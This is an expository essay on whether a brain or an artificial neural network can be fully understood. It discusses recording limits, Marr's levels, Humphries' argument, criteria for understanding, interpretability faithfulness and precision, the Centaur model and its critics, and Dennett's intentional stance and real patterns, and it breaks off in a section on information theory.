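# Can the brain be fully understood, and what would count as understanding a mind?

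## The question and the terms it needs

Neuroscientists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone could ever fully understand a brain. Artificial intelligence researchers joined the dispute more recently because they face much the same difficulty with machines that people built. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units connected by adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes gradually until the network does its task well. After training, anyone with the file can read every number exactly, run the network repeatedly on the same input and inspect every intermediate value. Still, nobody can fully explain how a large network does what it does. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes relating structure to behaviour as very challenging once a network has billions of these numbers,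 and adds that neuroscientists have had the same problem for decades.

We don't even have complete readings of a brain. A human brain has more than 86 billion neurons, joined by some 100 trillion synapses (Gawrylewski, *The brain, solved*). Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once, cell by cell. Even in *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with about 300 neurons, recordings cover roughly half. In mice they cover about a million cells, some 1 per cent of the brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers had fully checked 104 of the piece's roughly 16,000 neurons.

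### Neurons, weights and wiring maps

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. Most mammalian neurons send signals as spikes, electrical pulses that last about two milliseconds. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) cites some neurons that spike less than once in ten seconds and others that spike 500 times a second. A synapse is the junction at which one neuron acts on another. Some synapses have a stronger effect than others, and learning changes their strength.

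The units of an artificial network are much simpler. A unit receives numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ from other units and computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where f is a simple fixed function and b a constant that training also sets. The w's are the weights, and each sets how strongly one unit affects another, as the strength of a synapse does in a brain. The result, a, is the unit's activation, the counterpart of a neuron's activity. In a trained network the weights stay put from one input to the next, while the activations differ every time. Brains do not keep the two apart so neatly, since synapses go on changing while the brain is at work. "Neural system" is a convenient name for either kind, brain or artificial network, wherever the difference does not matter.

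A pattern of activity is a representation when it stands for something, such as an edge in an image, and later steps in the system use it that way. Finding representations is a large part of the work on both kinds of neural system, because activations don't come labeled with what they stand for.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers the brain and nerve cord of a single male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons according to the WebWire press release *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares a brain scan to the weights of a neural network, but it means a scan that captures the strengths of the connections as well as their layout. Nearly all existing maps come from electron microscopes, which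 show where a synapse is but, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, little about the molecules that determine how strong it is or how readily the cell fires. When experimenters switched on neurons in the worm with light and watched which others responded, the signals often took routes that the wiring would not have predicted, because neurons also signal chemically outside their synapses.

A mechanism consists of parts, their activities and their organisation, which together produce some phenomenon. The fly connectome supplies the parts and much of the organisation, but few of the activities. According to ilsoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, days after the map's release a developer named Alex Wormuth fed brightness and colour from the video game *Doom* into simulated visual neurons of the fly and turned the resulting activity into moves and shots. Wormuth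 himself chose which cells controlled which commands, and his design does not reproduce how the fly controls its body.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr set out three questions that a full account of any information processor has to answer. He illustrated them with a cash register.

Marr's computational level describes what a machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition meets people's expectations of a bill. A free item should leave the total unchanged. Neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles should affect the total, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its charge. Multiplication fails the first requirement, since one free item would bring the whole bill to zero.

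The level of algorithm and representation describes the steps by which the register computes and the symbols it uses. To add 89 and 12, a register that works in decimal digits adds 9 and 2, writes 1, carries 1, and ends with 101. One that works in binary adds 1011001 and 0001100 to get 1100101, which is the same number in other symbols. The choice of symbols affects which properties of a number are easy to see. Decimal notation makes it obvious whether a number is a power of ten, but makes it hard to see whether it is a power of two.

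The level of implementation concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. Old cash registers had gearwheels and newer ones have chips, and a child with a pencil may follow the same decimal procedure as either.

The answers constrain one another only loosely. A theory at one level can usually be implemented in several ways at the level below, as the entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) explains. Marr's levels are levels of analysis, so one can ask all three questions about a single small circuit or a whole brain. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) warn against the common mistake of thinking that the levels run from small parts to large ones.

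Reading every weight of a trained network is therefore like having a complete parts list for the cash register. The list helps greatly in understanding the implementation, but it need not mention addition. In 2024, He and colleagues observed that research on trained networks had concentrated on implementation, with some work starting on algorithms, while the computational level remained relatively unexplored.

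### Five questions in one

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, collected answers from leading neuroscientists for *Will we ever understand the brain?* Mark Walton of Oxford replied that he did not think anyone ever would. He expected neuroscientists to learn about the brain in much more detail, but wondered whether they would ever have anything useful to say about how great novels come about. Another respondent thought people would never know when they had understood the brain. Both are pessimists, but they doubt different things. The phrase "understandable in principle" covers both doubts and several more, at least five questions in all.

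1. Is there an explanation at all? Every physical system has causes, so a "no" has to mean something stronger, namely that no account of the system exists beyond the full record of what each part did.
2. Can anyone measure the facts that the explanation needs?
3. Is there a short explanation, or does every accurate account run to nearly the length of the system itself?
4. Could anybody find it? A short key opens an encrypted message, and the message may stay unread for ever all the same.
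5. Could a human grasp it, once someone had found it?

These questions can have different answers. Measurement is no obstacle to understanding a trained neural network, but we can still doubt whether an explanation of it would be short enough, whether anyone could find it, and whether a person could grasp it. So it doesn't follow from the difficulty of recording neurons that minds are beyond comprehension.

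The question about grasp also depends on whether "a human" means one person or the whole profession. Yarkoni (2018), in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, expects neuroscientists to collectively gain orders of magnitude more knowledge, but is not at all sure that any individual neuroscientist will understand the brain correspondingly better. A more radical worry is that human minds might be "cognitively closed" to some parts of the world. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, try to clarify what that claim could mean.

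Two further distinctions apply to all five. The first is between practice and principle. Something impossible in practice, with present instruments and budgets, may be possible in principle, which can mean that logic allows it or, more demandingly, that physics does. The second is between understanding something perfectly and understanding it well enough for a purpose. A mechanic who can find and replace a worn gearwheel understands the cash register well enough to repair it, without knowing the metallurgy of brass. Much of the disagreement about brains is over whether the mechanic's kind of knowledge is enough.

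### Humphries' three conditions

The neuroscientist Mark Humphries separates some of these questions in *The limits of neuroscience*, an essay for The Transmitter. He argues that neuroscience can end in an understanding of the brain only if three conditions hold: there is a finite amount to know, that knowledge is physically accessible, and people can understand what they obtain. His second and third conditions correspond to the questions about measurement and grasp. He sets no separate condition for whether a short explanation exists or whether anyone would find it.

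His reason for doubting that knowledge is finite comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation has details that are hard to vary without spoiling its predictions. The gods are a bad explanation of the seasons because one can swap the gods and their motives freely and still predict four seasons. The Earth's tilt is a good explanation because without it there would be no seasons, and no opposite pattern in the two hemispheres. But every good explanation raises the question of why its details are as they are, so there is always more to know. No ultimate explanation could end these questions, because if its details could vary it would be a bad explanation, and if they could not, it would still leave unexplained why this explanation is true and no other.

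Even if all of that is right, it does not follow that the brain is beyond understanding. A question can be answered when endless further questions remain, as the tilt of the Earth explains the seasons to someone who has no idea why the Earth tilts. The further questions also tend to stop being about brains. If we keep asking why neurons have the ion channels they have, the answers soon come from evolutionary history or chemistry. Knowledge of brains could be finite even if knowledge as a whole is infinite. Humphries' first condition is necessary only if "understanding the brain" means answering every question anyone could raise about it, and nobody understands the seasons by that standard.

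In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, John Horgan raises a different objection to Deutsch. He sees a contradiction in wanting science to solve the deepest mysteries and also to have more of them forever. The two wishes seem consistent if each solution raises a new problem. Horgan also thinks science may never end, but for the opposite reason, that people will never achieve total self-knowledge. Unlike Deutsch's reason, this is a ground for pessimism about understanding minds.

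Humphries makes a more concrete case against access. Suppose a full causal account of behaviour required recording a large fraction of the neurons in a human brain individually and simultaneously, while stimulating another large, overlapping set, and that light were the only way to do this. The number of photons would be vast. Brain tissue scatters them, so the signals of neighbouring cells would blur into noise. More photons also bring more heat, which makes neurons fire or stops them firing, so the measurement would change the activity it was meant to observe. Getting light and lenses to the deeper structures would destroy many neurons on the way.

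Marblestone and colleagues had estimated these limits for the mouse. Visible and near-infrared light scatters after some 25 to 200 micrometres of tissue, and a mouse brain is several millimetres across. Tissue survives a rise of about 2 °C for some hours, which they roughly estimate corresponds to 40 milliwatts of steady extra heat in the whole brain. Taking one yes-or-no reading from each of 75 million neurons a thousand times a second produces 75 billion bits a second. In 2013 every existing method fell short by orders of magnitude in some respect. But they also list possible ways around the limits: light detectors implanted within a few scattering lengths of the cells, ultrasound to carry the data out, and molecules that record a cell's activity in a strand of DNA. Humphries' argument therefore depends heavily on his second "suppose", that only light will do.

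Since 2008, optical recording in mice has gone from a few thousand neurons to about a million, though the method is too slow to catch every spike. Zanichelli and colleagues still expect recording whole mammalian brains, neuron by neuron, to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Wiring can be mapped more slowly, because dead tissue can be preserved and imaged for as long as necessary. They propose learning in small animals how function follows from structure, then inferring the function of a large brain from its wiring map. Nobody can do this yet. If it worked, the simultaneous recording that Humphries imagines might be unnecessary. Access to the necessary data therefore looks doubtful in practice, but whether it is possible in principle is still undecided.

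Humphries turns his doubts into a sum. Give each condition a probability of 0.79, and the probability that all three hold is

0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.493,

just under one half. He offers this as an illustration of how quickly likely things compound into an unlikely one, and as a warning about compounding it is fair. As an estimate it has little force. The figure of 0.79 is a choice, and it sits right at the edge: 0.8 for each condition gives 0.512, and 0.9 gives 0.729. Without the condition that knowledge be finite, which the seasons suggest is unnecessary, two factors of 0.79 give 0.624.

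Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that the conditions are independent. In general the probability that all three hold is

P(finite) × P(accessible, if finite) × P(understandable, if finite and accessible),

and the later factors may differ a good deal from the bare probabilities. With 0.79 for each condition taken alone, the probability of all three together could lie anywhere from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on how they hang together. There is some reason to expect the upper part of that range. If there is only a little to know about how a brain works, fewer measurements will do, and the result is easier for a person to take in. One could instead read Humphries' figures as conditional from the start, each granted on the assumption that the previous condition holds, and his essay does proceed in that order. The multiplication is then correct, but 0.79 looks low for the later factors,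 for the same reason.

Humphries's fallback is that perhaps complete understanding was never the goal, and we may only need to understand the link between brain activity and behaviour well enough to fix it when it goes wrong. He thinks prediction could achieve that. The past decade of artificial intelligence, from face recognition to language generation, has shown that prediction can advance much faster than understanding.

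Repair, however, requires harder predictions, because a drug or an implanted electrode puts the brain into a state that may never have occurred in the recordings from which a model learned. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. They also note that many different models often fit recordings of undisturbed activity equally well, and that choosing between them requires targeted interference with the neurons. Humphries does include the effects of interventions among the things to predict. Predicting those effects requires less of the human mind than full understanding would, but it still faces the problem of access, because someone has to disturb enough neurons and record what follows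 to know what a treatment will do.

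## What counts as understanding how a system works

Whether repairing a brain counts as understanding it, or only as a substitute, depends on the definition of understanding, and neuroscientists do not share one. Twelve interviews that the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre published in August 2025 show how widely their definitions differ. Arjun Bharioke, who works on vision in Basel, would be satisfied if he could look at the connections and activity of a circuit of neurons and correctly guess what a given neuron would do. A replica of the circuit would not be enough for him. Dileep George of DeepMind wants to build a system as flexible as a person and then map it in detail onto the brain's microcircuits. Peter Dayan of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics would accept a coarse, inaccurate model if it answered most of his questions and helped to design treatments. Botond Roska, also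 in Basel, would go further than single cells, because the genes and proteins in each cell also need explaining.

Emily Murphy, a law professor, replied by asking "For what purpose?", as lawyers do about evidence. Doctors understand the brain stem well enough to know that the irreversible loss of certain functions means death, but that knowledge does little to explain consciousness.

There are at least six criteria for understanding a system, both in this debate and in the philosophy of science: prediction, control, answers to what-if questions, a mechanism, a short description, and the ability to build the system. They usually go together, so the informative cases are those where someone meets one but not another.

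### Prediction and control

By the criterion of prediction, someone understands a system if she can say in advance what it will do from its state and input. Someone with an oracle that answered every such question about a brain correctly would meet this criterion, yet she could not explain why the brain does anything it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a trained network to such an oracle when its users look only at inputs and outputs. These users can trust the network's answers because of its track record, but the answers themselves give them no reason to.

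A false theory can produce accurate predictions. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, give the example of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who predicted the planets' positions well with a model in which they moved on circles that themselves moved on circles. They also cite a recent experiment in which networks were trained on orbits simulated with Newton's laws. The networks predicted orbits accurately but failed at related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned the laws.

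Understanding a system also doesn't always let us predict what it will do. Physicists can explain the motion of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. But they can't predict where a real one will be after a few minutes of vigorous swinging, because even a tiny error in measuring its starting state grows too fast.

Control is the ability to bring a system into a desired state, and repair is the kind of control that restores its normal state. In *What does it mean to understand the brain?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2022), the neurobiologist Michele Basso counts explanation and prediction as parts of understanding, but says that perhaps the most important part is being able to take a thing apart, or break it, and get it working again.

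It is possible to control a system without understanding it. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, but they still don't agree on how it steadies a patient's mood. Ben Hayden, another of Cashin-Garbutt's interviewees, accepts this kind of success. If an intervention made addiction or depression 2 per cent less of a burden for 10 per cent of people, he would count the problem as that much nearer to being solved, whether or not anyone understood the brain. Hayden has dropped understanding as a goal, which seems more candid than claiming that we understand lithium because it works. But when the drug fails, a psychiatrist who doesn't know how it works has little to guide her in deciding what to change. Understanding a system doesn't guarantee control over it either, since astronomers understand eclipses thoroughly but cannot alter them.

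### What-if questions and mechanisms

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that an explanation must tell us how an outcome would change if someone intervened on one factor and left the rest alone. For example, storms often follow low barometer readings, so P(storm | low reading) is high. But P(storm | do(low reading)), the probability of a storm after someone forces the needle down by hand, is no higher than on any other day. The reading helps us predict the storm but doesn't explain it, because moving the needle has no effect on the weather.

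Woodward's criterion also shows what is missing from our understanding of lithium. A psychiatrist can say what would happen if she changed the dose, but she cannot say with any confidence what would happen if she blocked only one of the many molecules that lithium affects. On this account, a person understands a system better when they can answer a wider range of what-if questions about it.

A perfect simulation is a problem for the criterion. Zahid Padamsey, also in Cashin-Garbutt's interviews, imagines a supercomputer that simulates every atom of a brain. Its operator could answer any what-if question by changing something and running the program again. Padamsey says she would still understand nothing, because the model is far too complex. Woodward has a partial reply. He asks for a generalisation that stays true over a range of interventions, such as "a pendulum four times as long takes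 twice as long to swing". One sentence like that covers endlessly many cases, whereas the operator has to run the simulation again for each one.

The same simulation also tests whether a mechanistic explanation is enough for understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a causal-mechanistic explanation as an unbroken chain from cause to effect, which explains why something happened by explaining how. They contrast it with explanations that point to a correlation (ice cream sells when it is hot), a purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) or a general law. A simulation of every neuron contains all the parts, their activities and their organisation, so as a mechanistic description it leaves out nothing above the scale of the cell. If Padamsey is right that its operator understands nothing, a complete mechanism is not enough. Defenders of mechanisms can answer that a proper account includes only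 the parts that make a difference to the phenomenon. That seems right, but someone still has to find out which parts those are, because running the simulation does not identify them.

### Short descriptions and working copies

Padamsey's own criterion is to predict how the brain will react using as few parameters as possible. Similarly, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* (2019) that people understand something to the extent that they can recover much about it from a little they hold in mind. For example, a pendulum's position over an hour fills a long table, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to regenerate it. A list of random numbers has no such shorter form, and there is nothing in it to understand.

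A zip file is a problem for this view. It is shorter than the document it came from and reproduces it exactly, but nobody understands a document better for having zipped it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that explanations are compressions of a particular kind, those that facilitate understanding. As a definition this goes in a circle. One way out is to ask what a person can do with the short form before unpacking it. The pendulum equation shows at a glance that a longer pendulum swings more slowly, while the zip file shows its reader nothing. (Whether what a brain has learned has any much shorter form is a separate dispute.)

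Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon suggested a more practical test to Cashin-Garbutt, which is whether we can build the system. He would not insist on an exact replica, since a version without much of the biology may still reproduce much of the behaviour. Teresa Guillamón Vivancos, a respondent to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, wondered whether people can fully understand something they did not make. Making something does not guarantee understanding it either, since people built artificial networks, which literally pass Paton's test, yet nobody can fully explain a large one.

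The builder's criterion is more convincing if the builder has to work from a theory. Ehud Ahissar of the Weizmann Institute has this kind of building in mind when he quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Building a machine from a theory tests an understanding that the builder already claims to have. If the machine fails, the theory needs fixing, and if it works, the builder can see how.

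### What a person has to grasp

Martin Munz, another of the Centre's respondents, described rare moments when an experiment's result suddenly makes something clear and scientists plainly know that they have the answer. Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated mid-twentieth-century philosophy of science, left such moments out of it. He held that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular circumstances, so that it was to be expected. A derivation may enlighten some people and not others, and Hempel left that matter to psychology.

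Hempel had good reason to be cautious, since astronomers must have had the same feeling of clarity about Ptolemy's circles. But his account is awkward for brains, because a derivation of someone's behaviour from the physics of every neuron would count as an explanation even if it ran to a billion pages, whether or not any human could understand the behaviour.

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt agrees with Hempel that understanding is relative to people, but he treats it as a skill that others can check, not as the psychological by-product Hempel took it to be. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One test of intelligibility is whether they can recognise characteristic consequences of the theory without doing the exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd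 of flying molecules can see that pushing in a piston will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls more often. What is intelligible depends on training, so a theory may be opaque to one generation and intelligible to the next.

In *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), Michael Strevens adds a requirement of truth, holding that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing that it is true, since a student can memorize a proof and know it is correct without grasping it. This account handles the hard cases well. The oracle's owner has no explanation to grasp. The operator of the simulation has something correct on her machine but has not grasped it. Ptolemy's followers did grasp an explanation, but it was wrong.

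De Regt and Strevens disagree about theories that are useful but false. The simplest theory of gases, for example, treats molecules as points without size, though real molecules have size. Strevens can allow such a falsehood if it concerns details that make no difference to what is being explained. De Regt does not require the theory to be true at all, as long as it is intelligible and the explanation fits the evidence. This disagreement matters for brains because every model of a brain that a person can hold in mind leaves out or distorts almost everything.

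### Same output, different steps

An explanation of an information processor can match only the processor's outputs, or it can also match the steps that produce them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw this distinction for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain trained networks by the causal steps inside them. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's as well. More exactly, let xᵢ be the activations at layer i of the network (a layer is one stage of its computation) and sᵢ the values the explanation gives for that stage. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that sᵢ is close to xᵢ at every layer.

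Two sorting programs show the difference. Program A finds the smallest number not yet in place and swaps it into the next position from the left. Program B takes each number in turn and inserts it where it belongs among the numbers to its left. Given the list 3, 4, 2, 1, they proceed as follows.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| After pass 2 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
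| After pass 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Both programs sort every list correctly, so program A, taken as an account of program B, matches B's behaviour in every case but is wrong about how B works. Interrupting the programs after one pass reveals the error, because the smallest number is always at the front in program A but may still be last in program B, as it is here. The steps therefore matter to anyone who wants to repair a system or predict what it will do in untested conditions.

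A faithful explanation is not enough for understanding. A copy of the whole network matches its activations perfectly at every layer, but it explains as little as the simulated brain did. The explanation also has to be shorter than the network and something a person can follow, and shortening it usually makes it match the network less closely.

### How precise an explanation has to be

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition allows for degrees, since it uses the phrase "to the extent that". The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob makes the same point in *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), where he writes that there is no such thing as interpreting a neural network, "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision".

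Vaintrob illustrates this with two silly extremes. One is to explain a large language model by an n-gram table, which predicts the next word from the two or three before it, using counts of how often each combination occurs. Such predictions are usually scored by their loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A lower loss is better. An n-gram table achieves most of the reduction in loss that a large model achieves over an untrained one.

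That is less impressive than it sounds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Guessing evenly among 22,000 words gives a loss of ln 22,000 ≈ 10. Suppose the trained network reaches a loss of 2 and the table reaches 4. The table then accounts for (10 − 4)/(10 − 2), or 75 per cent, of the network's improvement over even guessing. But the network typically gives the right word a probability of e⁻² ≈ 0.135, while the table gives it e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, about a seventh as much. Vaintrob notes that an n-gram table does worse than GPT-1, a small language model from 2018.

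The other extreme is to explain everything, including the noise. Some noise comes from the training data, which are a finite sample and contain accidents. Some comes from the random starting weights, and some from units that can only approximate the smooth functions a mathematician would write down. Networks also have spare capacity, and some of it may go to memorising single examples. Vaintrob imagines a quotation from obscure fan fiction that fans have shared a few dozen times. A circuit that stores it slightly improves the network's predictions, but explaining every such circuit would be hopeless. Similarly, "perfect" understanding of a brain, taken literally, would have to cover every accident of one person's growth and every half-remembered jingle, which seems more than anyone would want.

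Between the extremes lies a trade-off. Let L(ε) be the length of the shortest explanation whose error is at most ε. As we allow more error, L(ε) can fall or stay level but never rise, because an explanation that passes a strict limit also passes a loose one. The pendulum gives a small example. For a pendulum of length l, with g the strength of gravity, the textbook formula for the time of one full swing is

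T = 2π√(l/g).

The simple formula for a pendulum's period has no term for how wide the swing is, which hardly matters for a child's swing. But a clock whose pendulum swings 20 degrees to each side would lose about eleven minutes a day compared with the formula's prediction. Multiplying the formula by 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the widest angle in radians, reduces the error to about five seconds a day. Each additional term reduces the error further but makes the formula longer.

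How precise an explanation of a pendulum must be depends on its purpose, not on any fact about pendulums. The parent and the clockmaker need different formulas, and neither understands pendulums wrongly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude the same about networks. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, while a guarantee about a critical system requires a much more precise one. Crediting the researcher Nora Belrose, they add that one must also choose how to measure precision. An account that is right about 99.9 per cent of a model's outputs is inadequate for a safety auditor if the remaining 0.1 per cent are the dangerous ones.

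This is also why Dayan and Roska can disagree without either being wrong about the brain. Roska sets ε close to zero, while Dayan wants a model good enough for psychiatry and expects most progress there to come without detailed knowledge of the molecules in a particular synapse.

### Centaur

Psychologists have been arguing since 2025 about Centaur, a network that predicts human choices very well. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and wrote each one out in plain English, choice by choice. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees what each pick wins. The researchers then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each participant's next choice. They kept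 its original weights fixed and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total.

They tested Centaur on the tenth of participants whose data they had held back. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks. These losses mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a person made, while the specialised models gave it about 0.57. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

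Centaur also did well on experiments unlike those in its training data. When a familiar task used a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships, its loss was 0.51, against 0.61 for a specialised model. When a task had three slot-machine-like options, a number missing from the training data, its loss was 0.42 against 0.98. Centaur's activations also predicted participants' brain scans better than Llama's did. This is weak evidence of an internal similarity between Centaur and the brain, because the researchers fitted a statistical model from the activations to the scans, and such a fit can succeed when two systems carry similar information but process it by quite different steps.

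In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested how far Centaur's predictions depended on the task description and how far on the record of earlier choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even with no task description in its input, and in other tasks it fell behind them when the earlier choices were missing. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

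Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur does best. In one version they deleted the instructions. In another they deleted everything except the choices, leaving only a string of key presses. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading ones, and on two tasks with only the key presses. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

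The version with bare key presses is the most damaging, because it removes the options, so whatever Centaur uses there cannot be an account of how people weigh them. The instruction to answer J is weaker evidence. Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and a transcript in which the participant keeps pressing other keys is good evidence that this participant is ignoring the instruction. A human reader asked to guess the next key might ignore it too. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better with the full text than with any of their altered versions, so it does use the task description to some extent. They don't reject the general approach. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who gave an outside view in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thought that four tasks could not refute the wider programme but were enough to shift the burden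 of proof.

Other critics raised the what-if questions. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, relays the complaint that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes this to the model lacking even the most basic constraints on human cognition. It adds that even if Centaur did behave like a human, it is unclear what psychologists would have learned from it for their theories. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) also argues that the model is on the way to a unified account of behaviour but not of cognition, since it proposes no mechanisms and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity.

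Live Science asked Binz and colleagues, who created Centaur, about Liu and Ding's findings, but had no response by the time it published. The original Centaur paper is relevant to part of the criticism, because it calls the model a step towards a unified theory and leaves it to future research to turn the model into one. By its creators' own description, then, Centaur is a predictor that might lead to a theory. The tests with missing text are evidence about how much of human thought could be extracted from it.

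### Whether accuracy costs understanding

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, had argued before Centaur that this situation was to be expected. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2021) she examines models of the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, and of the visual system. Artificial networks predict better there than the older models did, and she argues that scientists pay for the accuracy in understanding. A classic model of a motor neuron shows what they give up. It sets the neuron's firing rate at

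r = b + k cos(θ − θ₀),

where θ is the direction in which the arm moves. Anyone who knows what a cosine is can see that the neuron fires most when the arm moves in direction θ₀ and least when it moves the opposite way. This is de Regt's kind of intelligibility. A network with thousands of weights may predict the movement better, but nobody can read such a consequence off it. Chirimuuta concludes that scientists can gain understanding from models that are not strictly true, which puts her at odds with Strevens.

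Serre and Pavlick have a similar worry about a network that predicts activity in the visual cortex of mice. Its predictions hold for new images and new animals, and its weights even contain information about the types of neuron. But it has not revealed how the circuits compute, and they see a danger of replacing one black box with another of comparable complexity.

The trade-off can arise because the models a person can grasp are only some of all possible models. The best of them can never predict better than the best model overall, but it may predict equally well. The size of any gap depends on the system.

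In one experiment, Binz and colleagues closed the gap. Participants had chosen between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. It proposed that people pick the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers scored this rule by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so the rule had missed something predictable in the choices.

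They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, the participant had taken the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict order of the two considerations with a weighted average. The new rule fits in a sentence and reached 71.7, as good as Centaur. Centaur's predictions helped the researchers understand the choices, because they could use them to measure how much was left to explain and find where to look. But each choice involved only eight good-or-bad ratings, and a rule that short may not exist for a motor cortex.

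## Understanding a mind through beliefs, goals and reasons

The rule that Binz and colleagues found for the product choices can be stated in one sentence because it covers only what the participants took into account, not what their neurons did. People routinely explain one another this way. When a woman takes an umbrella to work, her neighbour infers that she expects rain and wants to stay dry, and he could do so without knowing that neurons exist. So understanding a mind may be a different task from understanding the brain or network that has it, and perhaps a much easier one.

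Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false. One person may believe that it will rain while another hopes that it will. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number, such as 0.25 for rain today. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and other such attitudes. Philosophers disagree about whether folk psychology describes anything real and, if so, whether what it describes is in the head.

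### Three ways to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances people can take to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, they work from its exact physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, they assume it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock without opening it. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

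In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared the stances using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, so an observer taking the physical stance can predict it perfectly. But certain groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid, and other groups destroy them on contact. An observer who tracks gliders instead of individual cells can skip most of the arithmetic, but may predict wrongly if stray debris breaks a glider.

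Enough gliders can make up a general-purpose computer, and the computer can run a chess program. The whole pattern would need some 10¹³ cells, which at a millimetre each would fill a screen three kilometres across. To someone who didn't know what it was, it would look like a hazy glow. Someone who knew it was playing chess could predict its next state by working out White's best move, instead of computing trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly. We accept the same risk of error to avoid calculation when we predict that a man will duck if a brick is thrown at him, without tracing the light from the brick to his eye or the signals from his eye to his muscles.

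### When a pattern is real

Dennett's account of what makes a belief real starts from a simpler case. He printed several frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, so each frame showed five black bars. He then corrupted some of the dots with random noise, more in some frames than in others.

A dot-by-dot list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A frame with little noise has a shorter description: the bars, followed by a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Information theory allows us to work out the saving. If each dot has a probability p of being flipped, the exceptions take on average about 900 × H(p) bits in the best possible code, where

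H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Share of dots flipped | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

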